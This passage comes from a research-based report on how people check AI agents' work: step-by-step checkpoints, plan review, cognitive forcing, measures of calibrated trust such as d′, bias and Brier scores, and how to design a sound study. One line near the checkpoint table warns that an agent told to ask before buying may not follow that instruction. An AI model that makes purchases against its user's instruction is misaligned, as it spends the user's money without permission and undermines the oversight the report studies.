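| Link each claim to its passage and keep the full document available | Fairly strong | Passages saved time without reducing the number of errors people noticed |
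| Reopen pages with the agent's filters and scroll position | Good for speed, weak for accuracy | HANSEL was clearly faster, but its gain in accuracy could be chance |
| Show what the agent did not find | Indirect | People often overlook missing steps, but no study tested this feature alone |
| List the agent's assumptions | Weak | The list did best in an unbalanced comparison, but people caught no more errors in the controlled study |
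| Colour quotations by how well they match the source | Weak | The colours drew attention to bad quotations, but the study did not measure corrections |
| Give arguments for and against the answer | Weak | People accepted slightly fewer wrong answers, which could be chance |
| Show a general confidence label | Very weak | People interpreted the labels differently and believed them even on wrong answers |

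Assumptions and missing information are worth including despite their weak grades, because participants in the Microsoft studies asked for both and both are quick to read. The greater risk is that a neat list makes people feel they have finished checking. A designer can reduce that risk by leaving out the green check marks and putting unresolved items at the top.

A user whose product has none of these features can write her own list of requirements before the agent starts, like the list of expected steps suggested earlier for reading a log. If she waits until she has read the report, she is more likely to list only what the agent found.

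## Checking during the work or after it

The displays in the previous section help a user check an agent's finished work. A designer can also make the agent stop at checkpoints and wait until the user approves or changes something. Researchers disagree about whether these interruptions are worthwhile, and their experiments have not settled the question.

### The case for each

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues argue in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) that users should take part while the agent works. An error that is visible when it arises can be hard to see once later steps build on it. In the museum example, a checkpoint after the price search could show "Child of five: $30, assumed". The family could then open the closed tab and correct the price before the agent used it. By the end, the guess is hidden in the $160, and the family has to work backwards to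 find it. Spreadsheets make this worse because each cell shows a result and hides the formula.

Zhang and colleagues, who built HANSEL, argue that users should check an agent's work after it finishes. People usually delegate tasks they could do themselves but find tedious or slow, and an agent that needs their attention throughout takes away much of the benefit. Watching a whole run also means sitting through many steps that don't matter for checking the answer. After the run, software can pick out the relevant pages for users to read when it suits them. HANSEL made such checks faster, though not clearly more accurate.

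Both arguments can be right, because one is about how likely people are to notice an error and the other is about how much effort it takes to look for one.

### A spreadsheet agent that stops at each step

Sabouri and colleagues built PISTA, an agent that works in Microsoft Excel. Before starting, it lists the actions it plans to take and the decisions the user may want to make herself, such as how to treat missing values. It then stops whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. PISTA groups the small operations behind each change into one step, because people who tried an early version found very small steps tiresome and very large ones hard to check.

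At each stop, the user sees an explanation, the formula, and the cells the formula reads and fills. If one formula fills 500 cells, she can check the formula instead of the cells. She can also correct that step alone. If later steps depend on it, PISTA redoes them in a new branch and keeps the original, so she can compare the two. Five of the eight people who tried the early version had hesitated to edit because they couldn't predict what else would change.

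The researchers tested PISTA with 16 people who had used Excel before, mostly graduate students. Each person did one task with PISTA and another with a version that changed the spreadsheet in one go and then summarised its work. Each task had five requirements.

| Average per session | Agent without stops | PISTA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Issues found | 1.75 | 2.12 |
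| Details in the participant's explanation of the agent's work | 2.94 | 4.38 |

Participants understood the work better with PISTA. Their explanations covered more of the agent's steps, formulas and reasons, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015). The evidence that they caught more errors is much weaker, because the count includes some issues that the tool pointed out, and with 16 people a difference of 0.37 issues per session could easily be chance.

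### Whether the added trust was warranted

In interviews, participants said they trusted PISTA more because they could inspect each step. Sabouri and colleagues see this as a way to calibrate trust, since people build trust from evidence as the work proceeds. Their results don't show that trust became better calibrated. The spreadsheets met only about half the requirements with either agent, so users had almost no more reason to expect a correct result from PISTA than from the other agent. Users' higher trust in PISTA would be better calibrated only if they had trusted the other agent too little, and the study did not compare trust with correctness.

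The average could hide an improvement, because a participant who had inspected one formula might rightly trust that column and doubt the next. To test this, researchers would have to ask participants how sure they were about each requirement and compare their answers with the results.

At least one participant checked less because of the added trust, and "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" with PISTA. Another trusted it more but kept checking by hand. Twelve of the 16 participants also felt more ownership of the result. People may look less hard for faults in work they have approved step by step, but the study did not test this.

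### How often to stop

In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues calculate when to place checkpoints. The eight people they watched supervising agents commonly looked at the result first and, if it seemed wrong, went back through the steps to find the first error. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the later steps. Adding checkpoints increases the time users spend confirming steps but reduces the time spent finding errors and redoing work.

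Their model uses each step's chance of being right and the time each activity takes. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimise the total expected time. Length matters because errors accumulate. If each step is right with probability q, and later steps never repair an earlier error, a run of n steps is entirely right with probability

qⁿ

If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each step right, a ten-step run has a 35% chance of being right. At 99% per step, that chance rises to 90%, but a 100-step run is still right only 37% of the time. More reliable agents therefore need fewer checkpoints on short tasks, but may still need them on long ones.

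Forty-eight people tried the checkpoints with a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. On average, they finished in 229 seconds with the checkpoints and 265 seconds when they checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5%. Thirty-nine of them preferred the checkpoints. The checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

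Two features of the experiment favoured checkpoints. Every run in the comparison contained an error, and in a run without errors, checkpoints only add time. The researchers also counted the agent's working time, which made up 78% of the total. Their figures imply that most of the time saved was the agent's, not the user's. Participants had to wait while the agent worked, but a user who is doing something else loses little when it repeats a few steps. If she is away when it reaches a checkpoint, the run stops until she returns. The experiment therefore leaves Zhang and colleagues' objection about attention unanswered.

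The model also assumes that the user recognises an error when she reaches a checkpoint. In 5 of the 40 trials with the first eight people, the participant missed an error. Once she approves a step, the model treats everything before it as correct, so a non-expert who approves a wrong step may later look for the error in the wrong place.

### Plans that look right

Correcting an agent takes the least effort before it starts, because there is nothing to redo. Many agents therefore show the user a plan first, but a plan can look sensible and still fail.

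In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights, with a simulated assistant based on GPT-3.5, an older model. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither.

Three of the six plans were flawed. The currency plan, for example, put two transactions into one step, although the agent could perform only one action per step. Among participants who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% said they trusted each flawed plan.

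Editing the plans did little to improve them. It raised the average quality of the currency plan from 2.0 to about 2.4 out of 5, but lowered the quality of the three perfect plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. The table shows how often the agent's actions produced the correct result.

| | Agent acts alone | User approves each action |
|---|---|---|
| User cannot edit the plan | 54% | 53% |
| User can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

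The overall differences could be due to chance. Taking part also increased people's workload and did not make their trust better calibrated.

The clearest benefit came when people approved the agent's actions in the task of planning a trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. The agent succeeded about 5% of the time when it acted alone and about 22% of the time when people approved each action. People could notice the mismatch by comparing the itinerary with the request, but to notice the flaw in the currency plan, they had to remember how the agent turned steps into actions.

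A plan also can't reveal an error that the agent has not made yet. "Look up the ticket prices, then calculate the saving" is a good plan for the museum question, but the family can catch the guess only after the agent has searched for the prices.

### Judging every step

If people can judge single actions, it might help to have them judge every step. He, Hemmer and colleagues tested this in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), with 233 people who used Wikipedia passages to decide whether ten claims were true. Each claim combined three smaller facts. Participants answered first, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their answer. The AI, also based on older models, was right about seven of the ten claims.

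The researchers divided participants into four groups. The table shows how often each group's final answers were correct. The first two columns are calculated from the published results for each claim.

| How people worked | AI right | AI wrong | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the whole claim | 86% | 34% | 71% |
| Judged the whole claim, then saw the AI's steps | 86% | 24% | 67% |
| Judged each smaller fact before seeing the AI's steps | 80% | 34% | 66% |
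| Judged each smaller fact and rated every passage | 74% | 32% | 62% |

People who only saw the AI's steps did worst when the AI was wrong, which fits the earlier finding that a reasonable process persuades people. People who judged each fact themselves didn't have this disadvantage, but they did no better than people who had judged the whole claim. They also did worse when the AI was right, because they rejected more of its correct verdicts.

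The researchers conclude that working through the steps helps when AI advice is misleading, but their evidence is thin. People who judged each fact did better than those who judged the whole claim on two of the three claims that the AI got wrong (26% versus 9%, and 63% versus 59%), but worse on the third (15% versus 33%).

The half of participants who judged the smaller facts more accurately got 70% of the whole claims right, compared with 58% for the other half. Some of the more accurate participants were probably just more careful or more skilled, but the result fits the idea that checking step by step helps only people who can judge the steps. Rating every passage took more mental effort and produced the worst results, so making users do more work does not necessarily make them check better.

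### Permitting a check or requiring one

A user can pass a mandatory checkpoint without checking anything. Islam, Sami and colleagues describe this problem in *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of their multi-agent system CoSLR. It helps researchers produce systematic literature reviews, which gather and assess the studies on a question by a documented method. The user has to approve the search strategy, select the papers and approve the final report, but she can complete each of these steps with a single confirmation.

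The researchers asked 63 people, mainly from software engineering, to use CoSLR for about 15 minutes, then asked how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". On a scale from 1 to 5, 35% answered 4 or 5, and 30% answered 1 or 2. People who identified as researchers did not differ detectably from the others.

These answers don't show that anyone would skip a check. Some participants may have thought the question meant checks beyond the built-in ones. The study also didn't measure the quality of the summaries, so it can't show whether 35% is too high. But about 70% of participants wanted more chances to intervene, which suggests many thought the existing checkpoints weren't enough.

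A checkpoint with a single "Approve" button lets the user check the work, but a click doesn't show whether she did. To require a check, the agent has to ask for something she can supply only by looking. In the museum example, if the agent asked "Are these prices correct?", the family could click "Yes" without opening anything. If it asked them to copy the child price from the museum's page, they would find the price missing and have a reason to open the closed tab.

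Islam and colleagues suggest saving demanding checks for the stages where an unnoticed error would do the most harm. In a literature review, these are the choice of papers and the final synthesis. At these stages, the user might have to open a cited source or confirm particular claims against the evidence.

### Making people think before they accept

The idea of requiring thought comes from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis are meant to interrupt snap judgements. Psychologists call these measures cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021).

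Researchers showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others saw the advice only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | Followed the AI | Picked the right ingredient |
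|---|---|---|
| Advice shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing people to think recovered less than half of the accuracy they lost because of the AI's wrong advice. Across all the meals, people picked the right ingredient about equally often with and without forcing (57% and 56%). People tended to trust and like the AI less in the designs where they did better when its advice was wrong. On the stricter test of choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking.

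Later work suggests that the choice of question matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Before reviewing the draft, each participant answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, about what would happen if a key step changed, about both, or about neither.

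The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Combining them with the what-if questions did not seem to help and may have done harm. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a designer who relied on their preferences would have chosen the less effective prompt.

Too many prompts can backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies found cognitive forcing made people defer to machines more, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. Users who have to approve every click an agent makes may start approving without reading.

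### When to stop the agent

The earlier decision rule also applies to checkpoints if L stands for the extra loss from finding an error later instead of now. A checkpoint is worthwhile when p × d × L exceeds the loss caused by the interruption.

L depends mostly on whether the user can undo the agent's work. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has chosen the wrong museum pass, and the family would notice the mistake at a checkpoint 60% of the time. If the agent has only written a recommendation, finding the mistake later might mean ten minutes of rework, so a checkpoint saves 36 seconds on average. If the agent is about to buy a $280 pass that the family can't use or return, the checkpoint saves $16.80 on average, equivalent to about 34 minutes of time valued at $30 an hour. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however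 accurate the agent seems.

In a long task, L is largest near the start, because more work depends on the early steps. An early checkpoint on the main assumptions can therefore be more useful than several later ones. The time lost to an interruption includes the time the user needs to return to what she was doing and any time the agent spends waiting for her.

If the user can't judge the step, d is close to zero and the checkpoint is almost useless, however high the stakes. But a single step is sometimes easier to judge than the result. For example, the family can see that a price has no source even though they can't tell whether $160 is right.

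| Task | If the user finds the error late | Can a non-expert judge the step? | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up ticket prices | The agent repeats a short search | Yes, by opening the page | At the end |
| Buying a non-refundable pass | She loses the price of the pass | Yes, by reading the order and the terms | Before payment |
| Building a household budget | The agent recalculates every figure based on the error | Usually, if the agent shows the inputs and explains the formulas | After the agent enters the inputs, and again at the end |
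| Changing a website's code | The agent may have to redo much of the work | Often not | On a test copy, before the changes go live |

If a product has no checkpoints, the user can split the task herself. She can ask for the prices, check them, and then ask for the calculation. For purchases, withholding her payment details is safer than telling the agent to ask before it buys, because the agent may not follow the instruction.

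## Measuring whether trust has become better calibrated

Citations, displays and checkpoints can change how much people trust an agent, but not always for the better. To judge whether a checking feature works, a designer needs to know which outputs users accept and how closely their trust matches the agent's accuracy.

### Accepting right and wrong outputs

The two most useful figures are the share of correct outputs that users accept and the share of wrong outputs they accept. Researchers need both, because a feature that made users reject every output would eliminate overreliance but be useless.

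Many studies report less than this. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance but only 8 reported underreliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the "agreement fraction". The paper also defines a "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which people change to the AI's answer. A rise in either fraction could be good or bad, since neither depends on whether the AI was right. The paper lists other measures that do take correctness into account.

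Suppose a designer tests two interfaces. With interface A, users accept 90% of correct outputs and 60% of wrong ones. With interface B, they accept 80% and 50%. B reduces overreliance, but its users also reject twice as many correct outputs.

Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons for such a change. Users may have become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, or they may have become less willing to accept anything. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who have to catch an AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures the ability to tell right from wrong:

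d′ = z(accept right) − z(accept wrong)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A user who accepts right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of zero.

Response bias, written c, measures the general tendency to accept or reject:

c = −½ × [z(accept right) + z(accept wrong)]

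A negative c means that the user leans towards accepting, and a positive c means that she leans towards rejecting.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 90% | 80% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 60% | 50% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.77 | −0.42 |
| Correct decisions if the agent is right 50% of the time | 65% | 65% |
| Correct decisions if the agent is right 90% of the time | 85% | 77% |

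B made users warier but no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. With B, they accepted 80% of right outputs and 50% of wrong ones. If they had become warier but kept the sensitivity they had with A, they would have accepted about 43% of wrong outputs while accepting the same share of right ones.

Sensitivity, d′, differs from the detection rate, d, used in earlier sections, because d is measured only on wrong outputs and so ignores false alarms. If every rejected wrong output counts as a detected error, d rises from 0.4 with A to 0.5 with B, while d′ falls.

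A feature clearly helps when people accept right outputs more often and wrong outputs less often. Adding sources had this effect in Kim and colleagues' experiment with Theta, a fictional AI.

Bias can change even when overall accuracy does not. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations had no detectable effect on accuracy or sensitivity (d′), but they lowered bias (c) by 0.19 to 0.34, so people needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present. People who knew more about such puzzles had higher sensitivity, but their bias was no different. In this study, c describes readiness to say that a theme is present, not readiness to accept the AI's advice, so its values are not comparable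 with those for A and B.

Irons and colleagues' experiment on AI-compiled data seems to show a similar pattern. Based on their published averages, sensitivity (d′) was roughly 2.0 for people who saw the full article and 1.8 for those who saw an AI explanation. These estimates are too rough to show whether sensitivity changed. But c was about −0.35 with the article and −1.15 with the explanation, which suggests that the explanation mainly made people more willing to accept the data.

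When each person judges only a few outputs, someone may accept all the right ones or none of the wrong ones, which makes d′ infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. With this correction, a user who accepts four of four right outputs and one of four wrong ones has acceptance rates of 90% and 30%, and a d′ of 1.81.

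### Why the share of wrong answers matters

If an agent is right with probability a, the share of correct decisions is

a × (right outputs accepted) + (1 − a) × (wrong outputs rejected)

In a study where half the outputs are wrong, A and B would tie at 65%. The designer might then choose B because it reduces overreliance. If people behaved the same way with an agent that is right 90% of the time, A would lead by eight percentage points. B would score higher only if the agent were wrong more than half the time.

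If only one answer in ten were wrong, researchers would need five times as many trials to see people respond to the same number of errors as when half are wrong, so they have good reason to make half the answers wrong. But the overall accuracy from such a study describes an agent that is wrong half the time. To estimate overall accuracy with a better agent, researchers should report how often people accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones, then recalculate using that agent's real accuracy.

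That recalculation assumes people would behave the same way with fewer errors. They might check less, since someone who finds an error in every second answer has more reason to keep checking than someone who finds one in every tenth. Researchers can test this by giving a second group outputs with a realistic error rate.

The share of correct decisions also gives every mistake the same weight. A user who accepted everything from an agent that is right 90% of the time would decide correctly 90% of the time, more often than users of either interface. Out of 100 outputs from this agent, users of B would accept one fewer wrong output than users of A but reject nine more right ones. B is therefore worth choosing only if accepting a wrong output is more than nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That could be true for a large non-refundable purchase, but probably not for a museum's opening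 hours.

### Comparing the decision with the user's first answer

Acceptance doesn't always mean reliance. A user who has already worked out that the museum pass saves $140 may accept an agent's figure of $140 because it matches her own. To separate agreement from reliance, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice. They then calculate two measures:

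- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the user switches to the AI's answer, among those where she was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which she keeps her own answer, among those where she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Both measures leave out cases in which the person's first answer matches the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the AI or just agreed with it.

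Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the AI's advice was wrong. For some participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its advice.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right (relative AI reliance) | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept their own answer when the AI was wrong (relative self-reliance) | 71.9% | 69.5% |

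The highlights raised relative AI reliance (p = 0.05) without a detectable change in relative self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, which seems too generous. The same group kept their own answers 70.4% of the time when the AI was right, so they mostly stuck to their first answer whether the AI was right or wrong. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are informative only together, like the two acceptance rates.

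In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found more sensitivity but also more reluctance in ten datasets with about 41,000 human decisions. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. These averages give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.43 and a reluctance (c) of about 0.63. The AI was right 77% of the time overall, and Berger and colleagues conclude that people both relied on it too little and judged its advice poorly. In one dataset, the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone were right 51% of the time, so they would have done better just by following it more often.

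A non-expert asked for her own answer before seeing the agent's may have none to give, or may need an hour to find one, which would defeat the purpose of delegating the task. Answering first can also change how she treats the agent's advice, and Buçinca and colleagues used it as one of their methods to make people think harder. Researchers can instead have a separate group do the same tasks without the agent, but this comparison shows only the agent's average effect, not who changed their mind.

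### Comparing stated trust with accuracy

Researchers can measure calibration directly by asking users, after each output, how likely it is to be right, and comparing their answers with the agent's actual accuracy. They need to do this separately for each kind of task. The agent described earlier, for example, is right 95% of the time about opening hours and 65% of the time about prices collected from several pages. Suppose users start out 90% sure of its answers on both, and a designer tries two checking features, X and Y.

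| | Agent's accuracy | Trust before | Trust with X | Trust with Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 95% | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| Prices | 65% | 90% | 80% | 65% |
| Average | 80% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Average gap between trust and accuracy | – | 15 points | 15 points | 0 points |

Both features lower average trust to 80%, which matches the agent's average accuracy. But X makes users equally doubtful about both tasks, which moves their trust closer to the agent's accuracy on prices and further from it on opening hours, so the average gap stays at 15 points. Only Y improves calibration, and comparing average trust scores would not reveal this difference.

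The Brier score is calculated from the same replies, one output at a time. It is the average squared difference between the stated chance that an output is right and the outcome, which is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. A reply of "80%" scores 0.04 if the output is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better.

Researchers should measure acceptance as well, since people with well-calibrated trust may still accept everything to save effort.

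### What other measures capture

Trust questionnaires usually measure trust in the system as a whole, and some items have little to do with accuracy. One item in the hotel-review study was "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind." Average trust was nearly the same with and without the highlighted words (4.40 and 4.45 out of 7), although people with the highlights followed more of the correct advice. By contrast, Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that with PaperTrail, trust fell but editing did not detectably change.

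Trust is not the only thing that affects whether people rely on an AI. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also mentions saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk. People may also adjust their behaviour more than their opinions. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022), a system's accuracy seemed to affect people's behaviour more than their stated willingness to accept the system.

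Confidence ratings usually record how sure users are of their own final decision. A rise in confidence is an improvement only if it is larger for correct decisions than for incorrect ones, so researchers should report confidence separately for each. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did this and found that people who missed an error were more confident with the new display.

Clicks show that a user opened something, but not whether she read or understood it. A low click count can also mean the display already showed the relevant passage. Still, clicks can help explain a result. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that measures based only on outcomes can't distinguish reasoned reliance from blind compliance. For example, two users may accept the same wrong price, one after reading an outdated price list and the other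 without looking at anything.

Editing distance measures how much of a draft the user changed. In PaperTrail's version, correcting one false number in a draft with 200 counted words lowers the similarity score by only 0.005. To measure whether users corrected errors, researchers can plant known errors in the draft and count how many remain.

The time a check takes doesn't measure how well it was done. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people given only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds per puzzle, while those who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds, with no detectable difference in accuracy. A faster display is an improvement only if users accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones at least as well as before. Researchers who time only correct decisions should also time the rest, since an interface might be quick to use on easy outputs and slow on hard ones.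 Zhang and colleagues did this for HANSEL and found almost the same time saving across all trials.

### How many trials a study needs

In the HANSEL study, people submitted 42 correct answers in 56 trials with source links (75.0%) and 46 in 56 with HANSEL (82.1%). The number of trials needed with each interface to detect a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

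The 7.85 comes from the usual 5% statistical significance threshold and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 75.0% and 82.1%, n is about 520. With 56 trials per interface, a real improvement of this size would reach significance only about 15% of the time.

A simple 95% confidence interval for HANSEL's effect on accuracy runs from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 22. A non-significant result from such a small study is not evidence that the feature doesn't work.

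Even 520 trials is probably too few if each person contributes several, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. If each person does m trials with one interface, and the correlation between those trials is ρ, researchers should multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each person completes eight trials and the correlation between the same person's trials is 0.1, the number of trials needed per interface rises from 520 to about 880, or 110 people. Having everyone use both interfaces can reduce this number, because each person's results on one interface can then be compared with their own results on the other.

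Studies of d′ need even more data. Detecting the difference between A's d′ of 1.03 and B's of 0.84 would take about 1,800 right and 1,800 wrong outputs per interface, before allowing for repeated trials. Most studies of agent displays are far too small for this, so designers can learn more from an interval around each acceptance rate than from a comparison of d′ values alone.

### Threats to validity

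Even a large study can mislead readers about non-experts if its participants don't resemble them. The Microsoft studies used employees of a large technology company, PaperTrail's participants were NASA researchers and engineers, and half of HANSEL's 14 participants came from computing and engineering. Such people may read logs more easily than most users or be more sceptical of AI. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of 22 experiments used lay people, but many of the tasks had little to do with the participants' lives, so the participants may have had little reason to check.

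Excluding careless participants can also distort the results. Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the PaperTrail study, some because they had spent less than ten minutes on each task and hadn't used the tools. Such exclusions remove meaningless data, but some real users will also skip the checks. Researchers can reduce this distortion by reporting results with and without the excluded participants.

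Older models limit what a study can show about today's agents. The HANSEL participants judged runs by o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 models that scored about 40% on the tests the tasks came from. Newer agents make fewer errors, and the errors that remain may be harder to notice. Seven of the 22 experiments in the review used a simulated AI, whose planted errors may differ from those a real AI makes.

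Time limits make checking harder. HANSEL's participants had five minutes per task, and PaperTrail's had a suggested 20 minutes to edit a draft about four long papers. A complicated tool may look worse under these conditions than it would if people had more time, though people at home may spend far less than five minutes.

Disputed answers make it unclear what counts as an error. When participants in the first Microsoft study looked for tuna appetisers, three results differed from the expected list but were reasonable. Another participant noticed an error and thought it was acceptable. Participants also changed their minds about what they wanted, and the researchers adjusted the correct answer to match. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, which a choice between "accept" and "reject" can't capture.

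A single session shows how people use an unfamiliar tool while researchers are watching. The HANSEL team acknowledges that a researcher was present throughout and that participants knew they had to submit correct answers, which may have made them check more than usual. People might check faster with practice, or stop checking after a run of correct answers. Raees and Papangelis found little research on how reliance develops over time.

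### A minimal study design

A study could avoid most of these problems without being very large:

1. Recruit about 240 people from the general public and use a short quiz to screen out anyone who knows the subject. Randomly assign half to the new interface and half to the old one.
2. Collect real outputs from current agents on tasks with one correct answer, such as ticket prices. Have two people work out each answer independently, and drop any task on which they disagree.
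3. Give each person eight right and eight wrong outputs in random order, over two sessions at least a week apart. Use the same outputs for both interfaces, and don't say how many are wrong.
4. Pay for correct decisions, but let people decide how long to spend and whether to check at all.
5. For each output, ask for the chance that it is right before the person checks anything and again afterwards. Then ask them to accept, correct or reject it. Record time and opened sources separately.
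6. Give a smaller third group the new interface with the agent's real error rate, to see whether people behave differently when errors are rare.
7. Before collecting data, publish the rule for success. For example, acceptance of wrong outputs must fall, and acceptance of right outputs must not fall by more than five percentage points.
8. Report both acceptance rates with their intervals, d′, c, and the gap between trust and accuracy for each kind of task. Calculate the share of correct decisions for several levels of agent accuracy.

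With 120 people per interface and a correlation of 0.1 between one person's trials, the study would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance of wrong outputs from 60% to 50%. If acceptance of right outputs stayed at 90%, the study would also have about an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of more than five points in that rate. The third group would be in addition to these 240 people. Asking participants for the chance twice may itself encourage checking, so if the designer can recruit a fourth group, it should use the new interface without those questions.
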